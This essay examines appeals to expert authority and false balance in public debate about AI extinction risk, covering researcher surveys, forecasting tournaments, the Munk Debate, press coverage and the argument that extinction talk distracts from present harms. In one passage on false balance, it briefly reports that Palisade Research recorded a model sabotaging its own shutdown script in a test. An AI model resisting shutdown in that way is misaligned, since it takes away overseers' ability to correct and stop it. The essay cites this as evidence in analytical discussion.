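Few readers can judge for themselves how easily people could regain control of an AI system, so most rely on someone who seems to know. An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing who believes it. Logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but people have to rely on it in daily life, usually with good reason, as when they take pills or board planes on the word of strangers.

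### When an expert's word is evidence

The philosopher Douglas Walton treated an expert's word as a reason to accept a claim provisionally, until someone asks a question about it that gets no good answer. Suppose a shopkeeper says that a chemist has declared the water in an old well unsafe. Walton's first question is how much of an expert the chemist is. A neighbor could also ask whether the chemist specializes in water, and what the chemist actually said, since "I'd want that tested" is a weaker claim than "unsafe". The other questions are whether the chemist is honest and careful, whether the chemist ever took a sample, and whether other chemists agree.

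When an essay on AI cites an expert, the hardest question is whether the claim falls within that expert's field. A water chemist has seen many wells and later learned which ones made people ill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop it only where events follow regular patterns and they learn how their judgments turned out. Nobody is an expert on superintelligence in this strict sense, because nobody has watched one come into being or had feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

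Some opinions about extinction are better informed than others, because a forecast of extinction has several parts and some of them have experts. People who train models know how often a fix for bad behavior fails. Security specialists know what an intruder can do with a stolen password, and political scientists know something about how governments behave in an arms race. A person can be an authority on one of these subjects and a layperson on the others, so an essay that cites "an AI expert" for the whole forecast is using expertise in one part to support the rest.

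The people who study catastrophic risk from AI full time know the arguments best. But few people devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary, so agreement among these experts partly reflects who chose the work. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that, before the event, put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at about 50% on average. When AI researchers were asked a nearly identical question in 2023, their answers averaged 16%, with a median of 5%. The two years between the surveys and a small change in wording may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably due to who chooses to attend such an event.

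### The godfathers

Journalists call Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun the "godfathers of AI", suggesting that they know AI as parents know a child. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio became alarmed at about the same time. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) includes a table of predicted dates for human-level AI. The note beside Hinton's prediction of 2028–2030 is just "Godfather of AI", with no explanation of how he arrived at those dates.

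Hinton's work makes him an authority on how neural networks learn and on how little anyone understands of what the networks have learned. That ignorance is an important premise of the alarmed case, so his opinion deserves some weight, though less on whether governments will react in time.

LeCun's dissent bears on Walton's question about agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including 10–20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio and below 0.01% from LeCun, at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's. All three won the same prize for the same line of work, so the
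achievements it recognized can't settle which estimate is right. Alarmed writers who invoke "the godfathers" and skeptics who invoke LeCun should both mention that the three are divided.

The past predictions of Hinton and LeCun don't help readers much either. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun's underestimate was more surprising than Hinton's overestimate because it concerned the technology itself rather than how hospitals would use it.

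Headlines often blur what an expert said. Two days after Coxon's resignation thread, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. He saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. That is a grave warning from someone who has worked on alignment for years, but people could lose control of AI without going extinct, and a meaningful risk may be well below 50%.

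### Letters and signatures

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, among them Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. The early list also contained false signatures, including one for LeCun, who said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilization, so people could sign it for different reasons. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signers why they had signed and found that relatively few expected AI to threaten humanity itself any time soon. Essays that count all 30,000 signers as believers in extinction therefore attribute to them a view that many may not hold.

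The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is one sentence long. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures were good evidence against the claim, often made by skeptics, that nobody who understands the technology worries about extinction. But the statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 90%. The center's page describes the signers as a "historic coalition of experts" in one place and as "AI experts and public figures" in another. The second description is more accurate, since the signers include Bill Gates and the podcaster Sam Harris.

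Signatures are also poor evidence of consensus, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and decided against signing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nevertheless asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed the statement, an estimate from Bengio, whom it calls "the most cited living scientist", and a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The paper reports the survey carefully, but 38% is a minority. It could have made a better case with an earlier round of the same survey, from 2022, in which 69% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

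Prizes impress readers even more than numbers do. Several Nobel laureates signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Hinton's prize, in physics, was for work on neural networks. A laureate in economics may know a good deal about how companies behave in a race, but a prize for studying the early universe doesn't qualify someone to judge either neural networks or company behavior. It helps to check what each prize was for before counting the laureates as experts.

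*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an employees' letter, states that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Some of its 1,171 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, can see that work in progress, which outsiders can't. Most signers also have money at stake. The letter asks only for the tools to slow AI development, so a signature shows support for having those tools, not necessarily for using them yet.

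### Long experience in the field

Skeptics also appeal to authority, often based on long experience in the field. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has warned for years that people overestimate new technology in the short run. Such experience is relevant because several AI booms have ended in disappointment, and people who lived through them have reason to distrust the next excited forecast. But it can mislead if the new methods really are different from the old ones. Brooks handles this problem better than most by publishing dated predictions and grading them in public every January, so readers can check his record without relying on his credentials.

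In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He had written to 193 fellows of the main American AI association, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later than that, and 25% said it would never come. But Etzioni had asked only *when* superintelligence would arrive. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that people can take a danger seriously even if they think it is distant, so the answers didn't support the headline.

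A newer result can be stretched in the same way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of that association, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to produce human-level AI. A skeptic can fairly use this against someone who expects bigger models alone to reach human-level AI, but it is much weaker against someone who expects researchers, or AI systems, to find new approaches.

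### Half of AI researchers

The alarmed side's most repeated appeal to experts, by far, is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in the summer of 2022. The team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

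Respondents to the survey had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight percent of them gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%. The median was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered 0%. The average was 14% for the worst outcome and 24% for the best.

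Smaller groups, chosen at random, also received a more direct question. The median answer among 149 people was a 5% probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among 162 people in another group, the median was a 10% probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more probable than the disaster itself. AI Impacts suggested that the groups may have differed by chance, or that a more specific story may have felt more likely. With 162 answers, chance could move a result of 50% by about eight percentage points in either direction.

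In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited a survey of AI researchers in *The New York Times*. They wrote that over 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been surveyed, and that half gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The whole survey was that large, but this result seems to come from the 162 people who answered the question about control. The survey had also selected people for their conference papers, regardless of employer. In a talk that same month, Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment and told their audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct.

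The short version changes "respondents" to "researchers" and omits the quarter who answered zero. If it rests on the 48%, it also omits the assumption that the machines will exist and treats extinction as the only extremely bad outcome rather than one example. This last change may matter most. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that many respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. It would be accurate to write that, assuming machines come to surpass people at everything, about half of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. That is still a startling view for a profession to hold of its own work, so an alarmed writer loses little by putting it this way.

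### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which was sent to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and answered by 2,778, or about 15%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question, so "half" now describes only the top of the range. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

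AI Impacts released the next round of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the technology as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The page mistakenly calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, though it also lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The answers date from 2024, so a writer who cites them as what researchers think now is two years out of date in a field where opinions change quickly.

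In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London ran a survey with 4,260 researchers in the final data. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first, with 11%, while only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The team deliberately did not ask for probabilities, arguing that doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and unsure their views are.

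The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". This is the skeptical counterpart of the compressed claim about half of researchers. A person who can name only one worry may well choose fake news, which is already here, and still think there is a 10% chance of extinction later. Both surveys could be accurate because they measured different things, but neither supports a simple headline.

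### The people who did not reply

If 15% of the researchers contacted for a survey reply and half of those say yes, the yes answers come from 7.5% of everyone contacted. Based on the replies alone, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, to 92.5%, if they would all have said yes.

The extremes would require very odd behavior, though. For the true share to be 7.5%, every worried researcher must have replied, along with only about 8% of the unworried. A milder bias is more plausible. If worried researchers made up half of the replies but were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up a third of the field. If they were half as likely to reply, they would make up two-thirds. Even a third would reassure few people.

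AI Impacts took several steps to limit such bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered $50 and sent reminders so that people without strong feelings would also take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

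This is strong evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median. It is less direct evidence about the share who gave 10% or more, which is the number people repeat. It also complicates citing the survey as expert opinion, because the respondents who show that the sample was not full of activists said they had at most talked about the subject a few times. They are experts in machine learning, but their answers to this question are close to first impressions. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, which slightly reduces this concern, although people who already worry have more reason to keep thinking about it.

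Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics complain a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. This objection is to the topic and does not show that the numbers are too high. Response rate also matters for critics who prefer the London survey. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people, and its final data cover about 4% of them, although the team reports 7.6% by counting everyone who started. The same caution applies to a survey that Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November, in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced work. How well that result represents the whole field depends on who was invited and how many replied.

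### Experts and trained forecasters

If nobody is an expert on superintelligence, perhaps people who are good at forecasting in general would do better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, tested this idea in a tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions alone, then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

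The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Individual estimates varied far more than the medians. Even without the most extreme tenth, they ranged from about one in a million to 37%. In a related experiment, the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who means one in a million has no obvious reason to write 5%. She is probably right about most of her respondents, but an estimate that depends so heavily on the form of the question is a weak basis for an appeal to authority.

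The superforecasters' measured record gives a reader little reason to side with them over the experts, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all topics and the experts were less wrong about AI. In September 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but one did so in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

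The institute found that participants who did well on the short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than those who did badly. The short-term results therefore don't support the conclusion an alarmed writer might want to draw, that the experts were also right about extinction. The superforecasters' misses are a good reason to distrust their slow timelines, but concluding that faster progress leads to extinction requires further premises about control and how people respond, which none of the resolved questions tested.

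The Forecasting Research Institute now questions AI specialists and skilled forecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they revised their expectations in April and May 2026. The reasons they give are often more useful than their numbers. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, participants disagreed about when governments would restrict the release of dangerous models. Some took Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived and that restrictions would soon follow. Others argued that governments would have less reason to act if companies restrained themselves. Readers can consider this disagreement about the effects of the same decision without first deciding whom to trust.

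## False balance and false choices between risks

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favors one. It can mislead readers even when the writer quotes every expert accurately. Alarmed and skeptical writers both accuse journalists of it. A false choice means presenting two concerns as competing when people could address both. In essays on AI, the two concerns are usually the harm AI does today and the harm it might do later.

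### The climate precedent

The charge of false balance became familiar through research on climate reporting. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news stories about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% stressed doubts about that contribution, and the remaining 6% mentioned only the human contribution.

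The Boykoffs blamed professional habit rather than politics. A reporter on a deadline rarely has the time or training to check a scientific claim, and quoting one person from each side takes the place of checking. The Boykoffs called the coverage biased because it diverged from the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They judged that the 35% came closest to the science. So a reporter can mention dissenters without creating false balance, as long as the story doesn't give them the same weight as the consensus.

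The Boykoffs also examined how the newspapers covered proposals for action, and treated the need for immediate, mandatory measures as part of the consensus. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a problem with false balance, but objects that the Boykoffs confuse scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The same confusion is easy to make with AI. Even if all scientists agreed that a danger was real, citizens could reasonably disagree about a ban, and a newspaper that gave both sides of that disagreement equal room would not be distorting the science.

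### What the charge assumes

Calling a balance false requires knowing how the evidence or opinion divides. The Boykoffs could look this up in the IPCC's reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in 2023 for a similar body for AI, and the nearest equivalent so far is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. According to its first edition, published in January 2025, expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varied greatly. A critic can cite this to object to an article that presents either view as settled, but can't use it to work out how much of the article each view should get.

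Surveys of researchers don't fill the gap, since their results depend on the question and on who replies. Experts don't even agree on which dangers matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts picked them. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes answers from AI experts who were asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that such a catastrophe is impossible. Another wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", and a third that the pressing risk was evil corporations rather than evil AI. These answers differ too much to help an editor decide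 which claims to leave out as misconceptions.

The charge of false balance is more convincing when the disputed claim is narrower. Palisade Research recorded a model sabotaging its own shutdown script in a test, so a journalist who gave half an article to someone who denied that this had ever happened would be guilty of false balance. So would one who gave equal weight to the idea that a rogue AI has already killed people on a large scale. The forecast of extinction, by contrast, depends on premises about causes and future events on which the two sides disagree. For most of these premises, nobody has counted the experts on each side, let alone measured the evidence.

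### Too much room or too little

Skeptics often say that warnings of extinction get more attention than they merit. In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that they were dismayed by the letter's "positive media coverage". (*Stochastic Parrots* is the short name of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.) That July, *The Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" from the fringes of tech culture. If that is right, a newspaper that treats extinction as one of two respectable opinions is promoting a fringe idea, much as the climate reporters did.

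Alarmed writers make the opposite complaint, that journalists treat a few dissenters as enough to offset a concern that many leading scientists share. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a center at Cambridge for the study of existential risk, supports this complaint in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) with an argument that does not depend on how many experts agree. He starts from a rule of risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts apply similar reasoning when they put the burden of proof on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm. For AI, he argues, wrongly dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about an imaginary one, so people who want to set the worry aside should face a higher standard of proof than those who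 raise it, and need to be nearly certain.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how much risk to the species is acceptable. Airlines have about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he takes that rate as a very crude upper limit. A risk of 0.01% would be a thousand times that limit, although LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% sounds like a dismissal.

An obvious objection is that this rule would give a hearing to anyone who predicts a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable in general but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer depends on the experts' estimates and shares their weaknesses. His rule also concerns only when a danger deserves investigation, and even an unlikely danger can deserve it. The rule gives editors a good reason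 not to ridicule the warnings, but it doesn't justify constant, prominent coverage of them.

### The Munk Debate

Staged debates give both sides equal time by design, which makes them convenient for studying the effects of balance. On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate before an audience in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

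Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. They first announced 61% to 39%, and later corrected this to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, because the rules award the win to the team that gains support.

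A skeptical writer can therefore say that LeCun and Mitchell won, and an alarmed writer can say that almost two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark at the end. Both statements are true, but either one alone is misleading. The swing is also too small to mean much. The organizers did not say how many people answered the email. If 500 did, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points either way, and people who bother to vote by email may differ from those who don't. In a note a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) told readers that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show this, because the swing would have been the same if 20% had switched to LeCun's side and 17% to Bengio's.

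Karl von Wendt, an alarmed blogger who called himself "heavily biased", was surprised by the result. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, criticized the debate for something close to false balance. He wrote that the two sides may have looked evenly matched to outsiders, though he thought only one of them was arguing from science. He thought Bengio and Tegmark's case was hard to follow for people new to it, while everyone already knows the reply that people have always been afraid of new technology. The Boykoffs had made the same point in a footnote, writing that new and complicated ideas take longer to explain, so equal time favors whoever is defending a familiar one. One of von Wendt's commenters thought the opposite, that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had relied on obvious straw men.

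The two-against-two format also hid a disagreement within the skeptical team. According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun relied on engineers to keep a superintelligence under control, while Mitchell expected AI to remain below the human level for a long time. Audience members could vote only yes or no, so they could not indicate which of these reasons had convinced them.

### Coverage in September 2026

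News coverage of extinction warnings varies from month to month. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the subject as one the public had dropped. Six months later, Coxon's resignation thread had brought it back, and a caption in The Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) called fears of AI wiping out humanity "pervasive". A critic could therefore argue that extinction crowds everything else out of the news by counting articles in September, or that it is neglected by counting them in March.

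*The Irish Times* introduced that article by telling readers that "the real dangers are not yet clear". This is a fair description of the whole forecast, but it can also let a journalist avoid finding out which parts are clear. Two days later the newspaper ran Mark O'Connell's column *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), which made an argument about motives, presenting apocalyptic ideas as serving the industry's hype and its pursuit of capital. Three days after that, its media columnist complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers" (Linehan, 2026).

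The socialist magazine *Jacobin* instead published two opposing essays on consecutive days. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, appeared on 16 September, followed by *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, who told readers that they must not ignore the dangers. Both essays are one-sided, and a researcher using the Boykoffs' method, which classifies each article separately, would count them that way. Someone who read both got a committed case for each side rather than one article full of "critics say", but many people arrive through a link and read only one.

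### The middle of two extremes

Some writers avoid choosing a side by describing two extremes, calling both mistaken and settling in between. A middle position can be right, but being between two extremes isn't evidence that it is. If one villager says a well is poisoned and another says it is clean, their disagreement doesn't show that half a glass is safe to drink.

The middle ground between estimates of AI risk depends on how they are averaged. Bengio's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and LeCun's is taken as 0.01%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, more than twenty times their geometric mean of about 0.4%, which is the midpoint in terms of ratios.

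Which position looks moderate also depends on the extremes around it. Von Wendt suspected that sitting next to Mitchell had helped LeCun at the Munk Debate, because her flat dismissal made him look moderate. Von Wendt suggested that the alarmed side do the same next time by pairing Bengio with someone like Yudkowsky. If he is right, a team can make its main speaker look more reasonable by choosing a more extreme partner, without improving its arguments.

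The usual pair of extremes is utopia and apocalypse. Gebru and colleagues warn against both when they write of "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Both extremes assume that AI will become extremely powerful, so evidence against that assumption would count against both. But sharing it doesn't make them equally mistaken, because if AI does become extremely powerful, one of them could still be largely right. Rejecting a pair of options is harmless if the writer goes on to argue for another, as Garrison Lovely does in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026). He also begins by complaining that people present the debate as a choice between these two, but he doesn't then place the danger halfway between them. He accepts that AI poses existential risks, among which he includes extreme disruption of the labor market, and argues that managing them will mean taking on the industry's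 power.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the contrast between utopia and dystopia nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what AI may do to poorer countries. It gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that came before today's language models. A writer who carefully balances the views of two groups in California may therefore miss a concern that neither group holds.

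Averaging can work when many people guess a quantity independently, because their errors partly cancel and the average is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. This requires the errors to be unrelated. Alarmed writers read one another, and so do skeptics, so averaging the two camps' views is closer to averaging two independent guesses than two thousand.

### Present harms against future ones

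In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The headline alone is a weak argument, because people can discuss both present and future risks. The editors made a better one in the text. As Price and others report, they argued that stories of an all-powerful machine encourage nations to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also argued that such stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and shut other people out. On this account, talk of extinction does harm even if it doesn't distract readers from present risks, because it changes who gets to set the rules.

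Gebru and colleagues also argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people see the machine as the one acting, when accountability belongs to the company that built it. They want laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products put out. They also want the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies have taken and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems. This is a serious argument about responsibility, and it would hold even if someone proved that the public can worry about two things at once.

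They also overstate their case when they claim that the pause letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The second harm on their list is the flood of synthetic media. Two sentences earlier they had praised the letter for recommending watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. They could fairly have said that the letter gave these harms too little space.

The argument returned in September 2026. Seymour's essay appeared under the claim that the extinction "fantasy distracts from the real damage", and Lennard used the word "distraction" in her title. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic writes that we "don't need to wait around" for a possible catastrophe, because AI is already wreaking havoc. That sentence doesn't rule out the catastrophe, but the title's contrast between hypothetical and real destruction may lead readers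 to treat evidence of present harm as evidence against future harm. Marcetic also makes a more specific causal claim, that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. Someone could check this by finding out why those institutions bought the systems.

Alarmed writers make the same move in reverse. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller, modern issues derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, objected in 2023 to people who minimize existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important. Extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program, but that does not show that work on one problem gets in the way of work on the other.

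Others on both sides reject the choice. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), published in *TIME*, said that the danger of doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a skeptical essay in *Noema* by the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues, recommends focusing on present concerns partly because this would also help against long-term existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains why it might, arguing that the social and political damage from today's systems could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. A society that cannot agree on basic facts, for example, will probably respond badly to a pandemic. This weakens the idea that the two concerns are rivals, but they still differ, since a hiring program could be perfectly fair and contribute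 nothing to the control of a superintelligence.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
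- It lets AI companies frame that discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today. It follows that such talk does distract, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues ask three questions about each effect: whether the pattern exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would detract from efforts to address present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They point out that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. They find little sign that companies steer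 the discussion toward the future. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They also reject the second premise as stated, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

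Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The other six authors list only universities and similar institutions. Uuk's job doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a good reason to look at it closely, and some of it is weak. The authors' main evidence against the claim that companies frame the debate around the future is one apology from Google's chief executive for biased images and a complaint that OpenAI had stopped employees from reporting safety concerns, and two episodes can't show how companies usually talk. They are also quicker to ask critics for proof of causation than to offer any for their own suggestion that the warnings strengthen the case for regulation today. By reducing the argument to four effects, they leave out Gebru and colleagues' point about responsibility. Still, they do show that the critics had asserted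 a chain of causes without testing it.

### Three experiments

One link in that chain is easy to test, the claim that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

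In each experiment, the researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks such as bias or misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The researchers dropped the capability question from the second experiment because it seemed to mix up likelihood and impact, but asked all three questions in the third.

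The headlines about extinction worked as one would expect. Compared with the control group, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The test of the distraction argument is what they did to ratings of immediate risks:

| Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
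|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, was clearly distinguishable from chance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The second experiment gave some sign of distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but after the correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce this result. Based on its figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

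Hoes and Gilardi's title says that the narratives "do not distract", but in the text they write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The careful version is right, and it covers only the effect of reading five headlines once, measured immediately afterward. Years of headlines might have a different effect. Ratings are also a problematic measure of distraction because someone can give both dangers a nine out of ten, whereas a parliament that spends an afternoon on one bill has less time for the others.

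### Laws, money and column inches

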